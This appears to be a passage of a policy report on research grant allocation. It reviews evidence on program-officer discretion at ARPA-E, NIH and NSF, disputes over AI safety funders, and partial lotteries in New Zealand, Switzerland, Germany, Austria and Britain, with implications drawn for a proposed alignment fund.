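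Much of this apparent rejection of peer review could be noise. The published averages and spreads imply that a single ARPA-E review had a reliability of about 0.23, which gives the average of three reviews a reliability of about 0.47. If ARPA-E had used a second group of three reviewers for each proposal and followed their ranking strictly, about 48% of the winners would still have missed the cutoff in the first ranking, assuming bell-shaped scores and 31% of proposals funded. The directors departed from the scores only slightly more often than that.

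The kinds of proposal the directors picked are better evidence that they had different tastes. Each additional point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. Among proposals with the same average, those that reviewers disagreed about were more likely to be selected, by 14 percentage points for each additional point of standard deviation. This second result lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. They conclude that directors favoured proposals with at least one champion, even if they also had detractors.

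ARPA-E's directors seem to have been better at ignoring one hostile reviewer than at following one enthusiast against the rest. The numbers therefore don't quite support the comparison with holders of golden tickets that the word "champion" may suggest. The most detailed model uses the lowest, middle and highest scores together, so it can compare proposals with the same average. In this model, a proposal with a lone supporter (scores of 5, 2 and 2) has about the same chance of selection as one with three 3s. A proposal with a lone critic (4, 4 and 1) has a chance nearly 30 points higher. These figures are rough, and a high top score counted for more among proposals with at least three reviews. The pattern fits Wang's exploratory result on rejected conference papers, in which a paper with a lone critic looked more promising than one with a lone supporter.

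Directors responded to the scores for impact and technical merit but hardly at all to those for qualifications and management. This could help newcomers, whom panels often mark down for a thin record.

Reviewers' comments also mattered. Several directors told Goldstein and Kearney in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the text. Some gave less weight to a reviewer whose expertise was far from the topic, or one they knew to be harsh. If one of three reviewers called a proposal "creative", its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher than its average score would predict. Words such as "novel" and "innovative" made no clear difference after accounting for the score. Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so the strong result for "creative" could be partly luck.

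The directors also considered the programme as a whole, which a reviewer who reads only a few proposals cannot easily do. In the battery programme, they funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium to raise the chance that at least one would reach the target. An alignment fund has a similar reason to support several approaches, but ranking proposals by average score could easily select projects that all take the same approach.

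### How the promoted projects did

On average, promoted projects did about as well as the others in their first few years. The table gives the differences in percentage points, adjusted for programme, organisation type and award size. "Market engagement" includes follow-on private money, a further government partnership, a new company or a commercial product.

| Result | Share of all projects | Promoted projects compared with the rest | Approximate 95% interval |
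|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |

The intervals are wide, and 165 projects are too few to tell whether promoted projects were half as likely as the others to lead to a patent application or considerably more likely.

Goldstein and Kearney ran fifteen comparisons of this kind and found two exceptions. Projects that directors chose despite a very low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three results. Chance could explain both findings, since fifteen tests often produce a false positive or two at the thresholds they used. Still, they are a reason for an officer to find out why a reviewer gave a very low score before dismissing it.

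It is also unclear how the proposals the directors passed over would have turned out. Program directors manage the projects they choose, so they may work harder to save one they picked against advice. The study appeared as a working paper without peer review. Kearney discloses that he invests for a firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E.

If review scores were very accurate, promoted projects should have done worse, but they did not. The directors may have spotted qualities the reviewers had missed. Equally, the scores may have been poor at predicting results, in which case choosing at random among decent proposals might have worked as well. The ARPA-E data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the agency never chose projects at random.

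Evidence from NIH is less favourable to discretion. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) examined NIH postdoctoral fellowships, which institute officials can award out of the order set by peer review. Peer review predicted later research success better than the officials' discretion did. Officials may have had other aims, such as supporting a neglected subject. Fellowships also depend heavily on the applicant's promise, which reviewers can judge partly from a CV, whereas ARPA-E's directors compared technical ideas in a field they knew well.

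There is no good evidence that program officers with discretion choose better research on average. The case for giving them discretion rests on the kind of research they fund, which depends on who they are and what their employer wants from them. Goldstein and Kearney stress that ARPA-E's directors could have avoided risk by following the reviewers, but staff described a culture in which the agency expected them to take risks.

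### NSF's memorandum of December 2025

NSF gave its program officers more power on 1 December 2025, mainly to save time. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals, its workforce had shrunk, and the agency had to commit as much of its annual budget as possible by the end of September 2026. The staff memorandum, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), changed several rules.

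- The minimum number of reviews per full proposal fell from three to two. Officers could already use fewer than three, but they had to justify it in writing.
- In rare cases where officers cannot obtain two outside reviews, a review by an NSF employee may replace one of them. The employee can be the officer who handles the proposal.
- An officer may recommend an award without a panel discussion if she thinks the individual reviews support it.
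- Officers should use their existing power to reject low-scoring proposals without discussion more freely, and panel members may no longer ask to discuss a proposal that an officer has set aside.

NSF justified the changes by saying that its officers generally have the expertise to make recommendations without three reviews. It also promised that external review would remain a hallmark of its process.

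If a single review has a reliability of 0.2, having two reviews instead of three lowers the reliability of their average from 0.43 to 0.33. If one of the two is internal, the officer has only one outside opinion, with a reliability of 0.2. If she wrote the internal review herself, her view counts twice, once as a score and again when she makes the recommendation.

Skipping the panel discussion probably matters less. Meetings add little to reliability and can hurt risky proposals, though they sometimes reveal a serious error.

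Panel members can no longer reopen a case, which seems more regrettable. Previously, a reviewer who strongly supported a low-scoring proposal could insist that the panel discuss it. NSF has since said it will experiment with golden tickets, which would give such a reviewer far more influence than the right it took away.

The memorandum narrows officers' discretion in one respect. It discourages them from negotiating changes to a project before the award unless they must do so to reach a decision or meet a legal requirement. An officer who likes a proposal apart from one weak experiment may find it harder to get the applicant to drop that experiment.

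### Political and personal preferences

The memorandum also exempts conference and workshop grants of up to $200,000 from outside review. Even these awards need final approval from NSF's chief science officer, to comply with Executive Order 14332, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", which President Trump signed in August 2025. The order requires a senior appointee at each agency to set up a review of discretionary grants for consistency with the agency's priorities and the national interest. Agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice, and appointees may not routinely defer to it.

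The order therefore adds a political check above the program officer's scientific one. Its effect depends partly on how much weight the panel's ranking already carried. If a funder almost always follows that ranking, people inside the agency will notice when an appointee blocks a highly ranked project. But when an officer can make an award based on two reviews and no meeting, there may be no ranking to compare the decision with. The appointee can refuse to sign, or the officer can guess what the appointee wants and never recommend the project.

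Political influence can be legitimate, since voters pay for the research and an elected government may reasonably decide that energy or cancer deserves more money. In its latest report on merit review, NSF's governing board recommended that the agency assemble its awards centrally and align them with national priorities. For an alignment fund, the danger is that a government has a direct interest in the findings. A minister who is courting an AI company may not want to pay for work showing that its models deceive their users. A later minister may want that work, and a three-year project could easily overlap both ministers' terms.

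Program officers have their own preferences even when they apply the same official criteria, so an applicant's chances may depend on which officer handles her proposal. NSF has two criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society. The National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) reports a staff survey in which 61% of respondents gave more weight to intellectual merit and about a third weighted the two equally.

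Discretion can also favour some groups of applicants. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* discusses "exception pay", in which an institute funds an application that ranked below others it rejected. In one sample, NIH funded an estimated 119 applications from white investigators with percentile scores between 35 and 59, and none from Black investigators in that range. Chance could account for this difference, because Black investigators submit only about 1.5% of applications. One would expect them to receive about two such awards, and they would receive none roughly one time in six. The figures are still a good reason to check who benefits from exceptions.

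### Discretion in AI safety funding

Private funders of AI safety have relied heavily on the judgement of their own staff and advisers. Their experience is the closest precedent for an alignment fund run by program officers, although it has produced more arguments than data.

One dispute concerned Open Philanthropy's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was then working on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. Its second grant provided $1.25 million a year and was about seven times as large in total. One of its reasons for the increase was an expert's very favourable opinion of a MIRI paper that had not been peer reviewed.

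In an online debate within the effective altruism movement, a philosopher objected that the funder had not said by what standard this was good research. The philosopher accepted that researchers in a young field disagree, but argued that a funder can still consult more than one expert. Even Kuhn thought that scientists in rival schools share some values, such as consistency and accuracy, though they interpret them differently. A funder can ask what question a programme is trying to answer and what it should have achieved in five years. Without such an assessment, the philosopher argued, any crank could call a theory "pre-paradigmatic" and demand funding.

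In the main reply, a supporter of the grants agreed that precise questions and five-year targets would be excellent, but said that formulating them was one of the field's unsolved problems. MIRI's founder had spent years writing to convey the basic intuitions and had reached only a small group, so there were few outsiders who could judge the work. The supporter also argued that a funder looking for rare, very large successes will often seem to be making silly mistakes.

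This last argument is weak because grants that really are silly mistakes also look foolish, so an outsider can't judge a grant by whether it looks foolish. The shortage of qualified judges is a stronger objection, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal adds mostly noise. But the philosopher's case doesn't require outsiders to judge every part of a proposal. A mathematician with no opinion about AI takeover can check whether a proof is correct and whether the result answers the applicants' question. The program officer then has to defend only the claim that the question matters.

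The supporter also opposed an open call for proposals because he expected existing teams to relabel their work to fit it. He preferred long private conversations in which the funder and a promising group learn how each other thinks. Relabelling is a risk, but private conversations favor people the funder already knows. Open Philanthropy has since also used open calls, including its 2025 request for proposals.

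In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group criticized AI safety funders more broadly. He had looked up the staff of five of the largest and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He said that the funders rarely used written scoring criteria, and that their rejection letters contained no scores and few reasons. He argued that staff who start with poor methods cannot discover this by trial and error, because the field provides little feedback on which grants worked. He proposed that funders publish a list of criteria with points for each, and let officers override the scores if they explain why in writing.

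Several grantmakers had replied when he raised these issues. One worried that applicants would do whatever earned points, such as holding hundreds of useless meetings if the fund counted meetings. Another explained that his fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no single list of criteria. A third had once hoped to estimate how much each grant reduces the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think that this was too difficult and that rough qualitative judgements are the best anyone can do.

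The critic had a personal stake, since these funders had turned down his own group, which then closed. Most of his evidence concerns grants for policy and advocacy. His model of good practice was a system for funding homelessness services, where an assessor can count beds and check that they are clean. Progress in research on the nature of goals can't be counted that way. Although a points system would not settle how much weight each school of thought deserves, it would force an officer to write down the weight she gives each one, so that others could argue with her.

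A 2026 proposal criticises the application process for requiring applicants to work out what the field lacks, design a project to supply it, and show that they are the right people to carry it out. Somebody may be good at only one of these. The proposal would have specialists identify gaps and design projects, and leave grantmakers to judge whether an applicant can do the work. This resembles ARPA-E, where a program director sets the technical target before anyone applies. The change would also shift power towards whoever describes the gaps, and in a divided field that person's school of thought would have a large advantage.

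### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to make officers write down their reasons, but a rule alone may not achieve this. For *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021), the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS) examined 540 grants from six NIH institutes and found that the institutes had funded 109 of them ahead of better-ranked applications. Department policy required a specific justification tied to the published call, but in 37 of the 109 cases the institute had offered little or no reasoning. The only justification in one file was "High Program Priority. Opioid dependence."

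In a useful justification, the officer would explain what she thinks the reviewers got wrong, or what the project adds to the fund's other awards. She should also explain why she passed over other proposals. The inspectors looked only at funded grants, so their figures would not have included cases where an official skipped a strong application for a bad reason.

Funders also need rules for conflicts of interest. When an ARPA-E program director has a conflict over a proposal, a colleague organises its review and manages the project if the agency selects it. This should work in a large agency, but in a small alignment fund, the only other officer who understands the proposal may be a former colleague of the applicant. The fund could then let that officer explain the proposal, but give the decision to someone else and record the connection. Financial conflicts are easier to handle. An officer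 who owns shares in an AI company should not decide on projects that test its models.

Fixed terms give program officers less reason to avoid risky projects. ARPA-E hires its program directors for three years, and Goldstein and Kearney argue that these directors therefore have no reason to build a long record of respectable choices. The term is renewable, according to the National Academies, so an agency could still favor cautious directors when it renews terms. Short terms also create conflicts of interest in alignment, because many officers would expect to work next for an AI company or a research group that the fund supports. A waiting period before officers join a grantee would help, though it would make the job harder to fill.

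A fund can also divide its discretionary money among several officers with different views, but it has to select them for those differences. If 30% of qualified candidates belong to the takeover school and the fund picks three officers without regard to their views, there is a 34% chance that none of them comes from that school. Each officer should control a separate budget, because three officers who had to agree on every award would tend to reject whatever one of them disliked, as panels do.

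Finally, the fund should publish how often it departs from the ranking. In the inspectors' sample, one large NIH institute funded 67 of 130 grants out of order and another only 8 of 184. Both may have had good reasons, but NIH kept no central record of such decisions, so it could not easily see the difference. An earlier inspection found that one institute funded 14% of its grants on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, ahead of better-scored applications, compared with 4% of its other grants. The inspectors found no broken rule but warned that such a pattern might look improper. NIH agreed to their later recommendation to track these decisions centrally.

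An alignment fund could publish the number of times each year that its officers depart from the review scores, broken down by officer and research approach, with the reasons but without the names of rejected applicants. To do this, it would have to keep collecting scores even in programmes where officers are free to ignore them, as ARPA-E does. After three years, it could also ask the applicants its officers had passed over whether they did the work anyway and what came of it.

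## Partial lotteries in New Zealand, Switzerland and elsewhere

A program officer who funds the proposal ranked twenty-second ahead of the one ranked eighteenth has to justify that choice. If the funder draws lots between them, it has to explain why both were good enough to win and why nobody tried to decide which was better. In 1998 the science journalist Daniel Greenberg suggested in *The Lancet* that funders should openly award grants by chance, since chance already played a large part. He also wanted funders to "look back and evaluate the science" after a few years (quoted in Stafford 2025, *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*). Funders have now held such draws for more than a decade, and they know a fair amount about who applies and what applicants think, but very little about the science they funded.

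### The case for chance

The best-known argument for partial lotteries comes from Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two of the researchers behind the pessimistic reanalysis of NIH scores. They argued in 2016 that if reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals will do best, ranking them is already a kind of lottery, and a worse one than a real draw because reviewers' biases can tilt it. They proposed a partial lottery among all the sound proposals. How much a funder loses by this depends on how much information the scores carry near the funding line, and the NIH data suggest that they carry a little.

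The philosopher Shahar Avin made a different argument for lotteries, that they help keep unusual lines of research alive. He simulated researchers exploring a landscape of possible topics, where height represented the importance of what they would find. Reviewers in the simulation could judge only topics close to ones already studied, so peer review kept funding work near known important topics. On large landscapes, funding with an element of chance did considerably better because it sent some researchers to topics farther away. The advantage depended on the size of the landscape, and nobody knows how large the landscape of alignment research is.

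In 2019, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modeled a grant competition in which researchers put effort into proposals to beat their rivals. Most of that effort is wasted when few of them win. If the funded share is small enough, science can lose as much from the wasted work as it gains from the grants. A lottery among proposals that pass a threshold weakens the incentive to keep polishing, because improving a proposal beyond the threshold doesn't raise its chance of being funded.

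Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues collect further arguments for lotteries from the literature in *Research funder's handbook*. Draws should take less time than long debates over near-identical proposals, and they treat everyone in the lottery band alike. They may also make rejection easier to bear, because applicants can attribute it to bad luck.

### How New Zealand's Explorer Grants work

The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the country's main government funder of health research, has used a lottery for longer than any other public funder. Its Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 over up to two years for ideas too new to have the supporting data its other schemes require. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*.

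Applicants describe the idea in at most six pages, without naming themselves or their institution. Three panel members read each proposal and decide, yes or no, whether the idea is potentially transformative and whether it is viable. A potentially transformative idea could radically change what is known or open a new path, and is more than the next step in current work. An idea is viable if the method might work and the team could make enough progress within the grant. Panel members do not score or rank the proposals. A proposal with at least two votes in favour enters the draw. Staff give each one a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them in ascending order until the money runs out.

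Bendiscioli and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which all three panel members must agree that an idea is transformative and two must consider it viable. If the members disagree, they can discuss the proposal and admit it if a majority is then in favour. The voting rule would matter a great deal in alignment, because a proposal that the panel rejects never enters the draw. If 30% of reviewers belong to the takeover school, the theoretical project discussed earlier, which only they rate highly, has a 22% chance of getting at least two votes out of three but only a 2.7% chance of getting all three.

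The council's early results, which Liu and colleagues report, show how much the panel decides.

| Year | Applications | Declined by the panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |

Over these seven years the panel rejected 308 applications and the draw rejected only 30, nearly half of them in the first round. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every proposal that passed, so chance played no part. An anonymous panel's yes-or-no vote decided the outcome for most applicants, although the scheme is famous as a lottery.

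The table also shows that the draw began in 2013. Liu and colleagues, who include council staff, record 17 fundable proposals and three winners for that year. The Swiss National Science Foundation's statement *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* incorrectly dates the draw to 2015.

The scheme is still running: University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) announced seven new Explorer Grants in August 2026, worth just over NZ$1 million. Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2024 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2023) list random selection as the final step. The council probably kept that step for 2026, though this is unconfirmed. The scheme's long-term future is uncertain because the government plans to move the council's funding to a new national board over four years, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Government to establish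 a new organisation for research funding* (2025). *A new funding strategy for the science system*, from MBIE, the ministry in charge, says existing contracts will continue and mentions no plan to suspend the council's rounds.

According to some accounts, a second New Zealand programme, the Science for Technological Innovation challenge, has also used lotteries. Neither Liu and colleagues' list of similar schemes nor the handbook's case studies include it, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

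### What New Zealand's applicants thought, and what the money did

Liu and colleagues invited all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019 to answer a short anonymous survey, and 126 did. Of these, 63% considered random selection acceptable for Explorer Grants, 25% did not, and the rest were unsure. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favor of using it and 37% were against. Several respondents said they would accept a draw more widely if the funder first paid for the outstanding proposals.

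Winners were more likely than declined applicants to reply and to approve of the draw. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of those the panel had declined. Of those who replied, 78% of winners and 44% of declined applicants accepted the draw. Weighting each group by its share of applicants lowers overall support from 55% to about 50%. The 2019 applicants replied before they knew their results, and 74% of them were in favour. That figure may be the fairest measure of researchers' views of the procedure, or it may reflect the optimism of people who could still win.

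The survey gives little evidence that a draw saves applicants' time. Three quarters of respondents said that knowing about the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their applications, and only 16% said they spent less time. The median estimate was ten days. If each of the 116 first-round applicants took that long, they spent 1,160 days in total competing for three grants. Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants worked as hard as usual because they still had to convince a panel. In Gross and Bergstrom's terms, the draw removed the reward for improving a proposal beyond the threshold for entry, but most applicants could not be sure of reaching that threshold.

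The draw also created a small experiment, since chance alone decided which fundable applicants won. Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre (HERC) reports a comparison of 88 researchers over an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The grant might therefore have reduced a researcher's output by as much as a third or raised it by as much as 39%. The 7% gain in publications that an earlier study estimated for NIH grants is well inside the interval. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, calls the results inconclusive and values the study mainly for showing that such a comparison is possible.

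This experiment compares people who got money with similar people who didn't, so it measures how a grant affects a researcher. It doesn't show whether a lottery picks better or worse projects than a panel. To find that out, a funder would have to compare projects chosen by lottery with those a panel chose.

### Switzerland's tie-breakers

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), which funds research in all disciplines, uses chance much more sparingly. It tried draws in a fellowship scheme that sends young researchers abroad. It expected many more applications and wanted to judge them with fewer resources, so it also tested whether it could do without panel meetings.

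*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) compared two procedures on 134 applications from August 2019. In the official procedure, two panel members scored each application from 1 to 6. The foundation funded the top group and rejected the bottom group without discussion. The panel then met to discuss the 67 in the middle, and could draw lots if it could not separate applications near the funding line. The simplified procedure, which the researchers only simulated, had no meeting. It ranked applications by their average score, which sometimes included a third reviewer from outside the panel, and used a lottery whenever the funding line fell within a group of applications with the same average.

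The two procedures agreed on 86.6% of applications when the simplified one used the same two reviewers, and on 80.6% when it added the third. Two random selections would have agreed on about half, because the scheme funded 54% of applicants. Bieri and colleagues call the agreement remarkable, since earlier studies found 65% to 83% between independent panels. However, both Swiss procedures started from the same two scores, while the panels in those studies had no reviewers in common. In the middle group, where the decision was difficult, agreement with the three-reviewer version was only 64%.

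Eight applications entered the official draw, and four won. The simplified procedure would have sent 19 applications into the draw if it used three reviewers and 23 if it used two. Averages of two or three whole-number scores are often equal, so the number of applications in the draw depended partly on how coarse the scoring scale was.

Without meetings, the foundation could have saved about US$91,000 over the two calls of 2019, or 55% of its evaluation costs, along with 31 hours of discussion. The saving here comes from cancelling the meetings, which a funder could do without using a lottery to break ties, although people sometimes count such figures in favour of lotteries.

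Meetings may also have helped women. The official procedure funded 29 of the 48 women who applied, compared with 27 and 25 under the two simplified versions. Bieri and colleagues suspect that panels took gender into account because they knew the foundation wanted to support women. The difference is only two to four women, but if the explanation is right, removing discussion can remove deliberate efforts to correct a bias as well as biases that the discussion introduces.

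The SNSF has allowed tie-breaking draws in all its schemes since 2021, but they remain rare. Twelve applications entered a draw in the two pilot rounds of the fellowship scheme, and in March 2021 the foundation drew lots for 9 of 278 project proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. Panels had found it hard to judge by eye which proposals were too close to rank, so the foundation developed a statistical method for identifying them, which the next section explains.

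The pilot did not increase applications, and no applicants complained about the principle of random selection. There were so few draws that this is weak evidence of how people would react if more decisions were left to chance. The foundation speaks of "drawing lots" and avoids "lottery", which it thought would remind people of gambling.

### Three other ways to use a draw

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder independent of the car company, awarded some grants by lottery from 2017 until 2020 in Experiment!, a scheme for risky ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering. Grants were up to €120,000 for 18 months. Staff shortlisted about a hundred anonymous proposals, and a jury of eight to ten identified those that were scientifically sound and chose 15 to 20 winners. The foundation then put every sound proposal, including the jury's choices, into a bingo drum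 and drew the same number.

Suppose the jury considered 65 proposals sound and chose 18. If 18 were then drawn by lot from all 65, about five of them would already have won. The foundation did not replace these duplicates, so it would make about 31 awards in all. Keeping the jury's choices in the draw makes the drawn proposals a random sample of all the sound ones, which is necessary for comparing the lottery fairly with the jury.

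The Austrian Science Fund, a public funder, uses a similar procedure in its 1000 Ideas Programme, which began in 2019. In the first round, an international jury found 43 of 401 applications worth funding. The jury picked 12 winners, and a computer drew 12 more from the remaining 31. A proposal the jury considered good but not outstanding therefore had a 39% chance of being funded.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, relies more on chance. Since 2022 its Fellows have only checked whether applications for small grants of up to £10,000 meet a quality threshold. About 60% do, and a draw among them decides every award. The Academy reports 244 awards from over 1,200 applications in the 2025–26 round, a success rate of 19%. If 60% met the threshold in that round too, each of those applications had roughly a one-in-three chance.

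| Scheme | Proposals in the draw | Awards decided by chance | Do winners know that chance decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants | All that pass the panel | All, if money is short | Yes |
| Swiss tie-breakers | Near-ties at the funding line | Very few | Yes |
| Experiment! | All sound proposals, including the jury's winners | About half | No |
| 1000 Ideas | Sound proposals that the jury did not pick | Half | No |
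| British Academy small grants | All above the threshold | All | Yes |

The German and Austrian schemes also gave each jury member a golden ticket. German members used theirs in only a few cases and mostly decided by consensus. The Austrian fund first let one member advance a proposal alone and later required two, but nobody used this right in either of the first two rounds, according to Bendiscioli and colleagues. An alignment fund that relies on golden tickets to rescue disputed work should find out beforehand whether its reviewers would use them.

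### Who applied and who won

Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that women received one in six grants in the German scheme before 2017 and one in four afterwards. The later figure matched their share of applications. The evaluators attribute the rise to the draw favouring younger researchers, more of whom are women. However, the foundation made only 67 awards before the change and about 117 after it, so the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −4 to +20 percentage points, and chance could account for it. The foundation also increased the number of awards when it introduced the draw, and might have funded more young researchers without the draw.

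The British Academy's trial has much larger numbers. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications per round rose from about 600 to over 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. If their chances relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their larger share of applicants alone would have raised their share of awards to about 16%, so it accounts for nearly all of the gain.

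The draw accounts for more of the change in the interim figures reported in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Non-white applicants rose from 25% to 35% of the total and non-white winners from 19% to 34%. By the same calculation, the change in the applicant pool explains about half of the increase in winners. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said he had not expected this effect. He thinks such an unusual step showed people who had previously ruled themselves out that they had a chance.

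Other trends could also have brought in more applicants, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowship schemes that kept ordinary review. They attribute about 500 additional applicants a year to the switch, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. One of the three authors works for the academy, and the results have so far appeared only as a conference abstract, but the design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison.

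This may be the most useful finding from any lottery for a fund worried about self-censorship. If people from minority schools of alignment research don't apply because they expect a hostile panel, a lottery announced in advance might persuade them to. But the academy's data cover ethnicity and institution, and don't show whether people proposed different ideas.

A newer British analysis is less encouraging. In 2023 the Natural Environment Research Council introduced a scheme that funds the highest-rated proposals outright, chooses by lottery among those in the next band, and rejects the rest. *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025), a report by the council's parent body, UKRI, compares four rounds of the scheme with four earlier ones. Women, disabled applicants and applicants from ethnic minorities had lower success rates in both periods. The gaps were about half as large under the new scheme,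 but the change could be due to chance, and the council had also altered other parts of the process.

By luck, the draw also left smaller gaps than a typical draw would have, at roughly 2 percentage points rather than 4 for sex, 9 rather than 12 for ethnicity, and 7 rather than 8 for disability. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could have done little more, because panels had disproportionately rated proposals from these groups as not competitive (UKRI, 2025). New Zealand took another approach and hid applicants' names during the screening. Of the applicants surveyed, 89% approved of this, far more than approved of the draw.

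### The British verdict

The UK Metascience Unit is the British government's team for research on research funding. In June 2025 it reported in *A year in metascience (2025)* that, after simulations and trials, it considers the evidence "insufficient" to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool.

Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, reports part of the reasoning. Choosing where the lottery band begins and ends is difficult and takes work. Also, if two proposals differ by 0.2 marks, reviewers saw some difference between them, and a funder that ignores it would have to explain why it doesn't also ignore a difference of one mark, or ten.

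The size of a proposal's lead can be used to estimate how likely it is to be the better one. Suppose that a single review has a reliability of 0.2, that single scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, and that three reviewers score each proposal. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a proposal whose average score is 0.2 marks higher than another's is really better 55% of the time. With a lead of one mark this rises to about 73%, and with two marks to 88%. A funder can reasonably draw lots in the first case and follow the scores in the last. It still has to choose a cutoff between the two, just as it already has to choose a funding line.

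The verdict is also consistent with using partial lotteries as a modest tool. A draw among a few near-ties, as in Switzerland, can't change much because it affects few awards. *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* (Davies and Ingram, 2023) describes a trial with an internal fund at the University of Leeds, in which six of 26 applications entered the draw for a single award. A wide draw like the British Academy's can change much more, for better or worse.

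### Careless applications and weak accountability

Critics worry that researchers will put less care into proposals if luck decides the result. The New Zealand survey suggests otherwise, though respondents may be reluctant to tell a funder that they made less effort. At the British Academy, around 60% of applicants have passed the threshold in each round since the draw began, even as the number of applicants has grown. Without the corresponding figure from before 2022, this can't show that quality has held up, but there is no sign of a surge in very weak applications.

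An increase in decent applications may be the bigger problem. If 500 more people apply each year and each spends five days on the application, they use 2,500 working days, most of them on applications that win no funding. The academy's awards average only about £9,000. A draw that makes each application slightly easier to write could still increase the total waste that Gross and Bergstrom describe. Reviewers also have more to read, even if they no longer have to rank the applications.

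Funders that use lotteries can answer the objection that nobody is accountable for a random choice. A minister who asks why the fund paid for a strange project won't be satisfied to hear that it was chosen at random, but the panel can defend its decision to admit the project to the draw, and officials can prove that the draw was honest. Switzerland's highest court allows public bodies to draw lots if the procedure is transparent and credible, and the SNSF films its draws. In New Zealand, a finance chief who takes no part in the assessment helps to generate the random numbers. NIH kept weaker records than these of many of its officials' exceptions.

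Funders disagree about whether to tell applicants if a draw decided their result. The German and Austrian schemes keep this secret so that colleagues won't look down on winners of the draw. The Austrian fund also wants to protect its jury from accusations of bias. That reason is questionable, because rejected applicants then can't tell whether the jury rejected them or they lost the draw. In New Zealand, rejected applicants learn whether their proposals were "declined" or "fundable but not funded". According to Shah, British applicants who lose the draw like being able to tell their universities that they passed the quality test.

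Some grantees fear that being chosen by partial lottery carries a stigma, though there is little sign of actual harm. In an early survey of German grantees, 48% thought that partial lotteries could damage a winner's reputation. Dagmar Simon, one of the evaluators, believes that the Volkswagen Foundation's prestige protected its grantees and that a lesser-known funder might have had a different experience. A new alignment fund would not have the same prestige to protect its grantees.

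### Merit, and whether the science is better

The most serious objection to a draw is that it ignores merit. At a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022, some critics argued that scientific quality must always decide, because otherwise funding becomes arbitrary. A draw loses almost nothing when reviewers can't tell the proposals apart, but the loss grows as the funder widens the range of proposals that enter it. Among the rejected conference papers that Wang studied, choosing by the panel's average score did clearly better than drawing from all of them.

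The Volkswagen Foundation has the only direct comparison between projects drawn by lottery and projects chosen by a jury. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, reports that 60% of projects in each group led to publications and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. She concludes that the foundation did not sacrifice quality for diversity. This evidence is reassuring but weak. Even if the evaluation covered all 117 or so grants, split evenly, the true publication rates could differ by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Publication is also a low bar for a scheme designed to find rare breakthroughs, in which failure was a legitimate result.

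There is even less evidence that draws lead to bolder research. Among the German grantees, 84% thought the procedure encouraged risky applications, but they had all won, and their opinion doesn't measure what people submitted. Austrian jury members found many of the actual proposals still conservative and "too safe". One board member noticed that the biomedical proposals she read contained no preliminary results, unlike those in the fund's other schemes, but the short, anonymous format and the explicit invitation to take risks could explain that just as well as the draw. In all these schemes for risky ideas, the funder introduced several unusual features together, so nobody can say what the draw contributed.

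Better evidence may come from funders that keep following both winners and losers. The SNSF plans to compare the careers of fellows who won a draw with those of applicants who lost one, but it holds so few draws that the comparison will take many years. The British Academy has far more cases, which Clarke and Adrian Barnett are analysing. The academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and the trial's first three years were too short to show what the research had achieved.

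## How to set up a draw

A funder that wants to use a lottery must first decide at what stage of the competition to hold the draw. It must then decide which proposals enter, what chance each has of winning, and how to convince outsiders that the draw was honest.

### Where the draw falls

Chance has the smallest role in a tie-break like Switzerland's, and reviewers do nearly all the work they would have done anyway.

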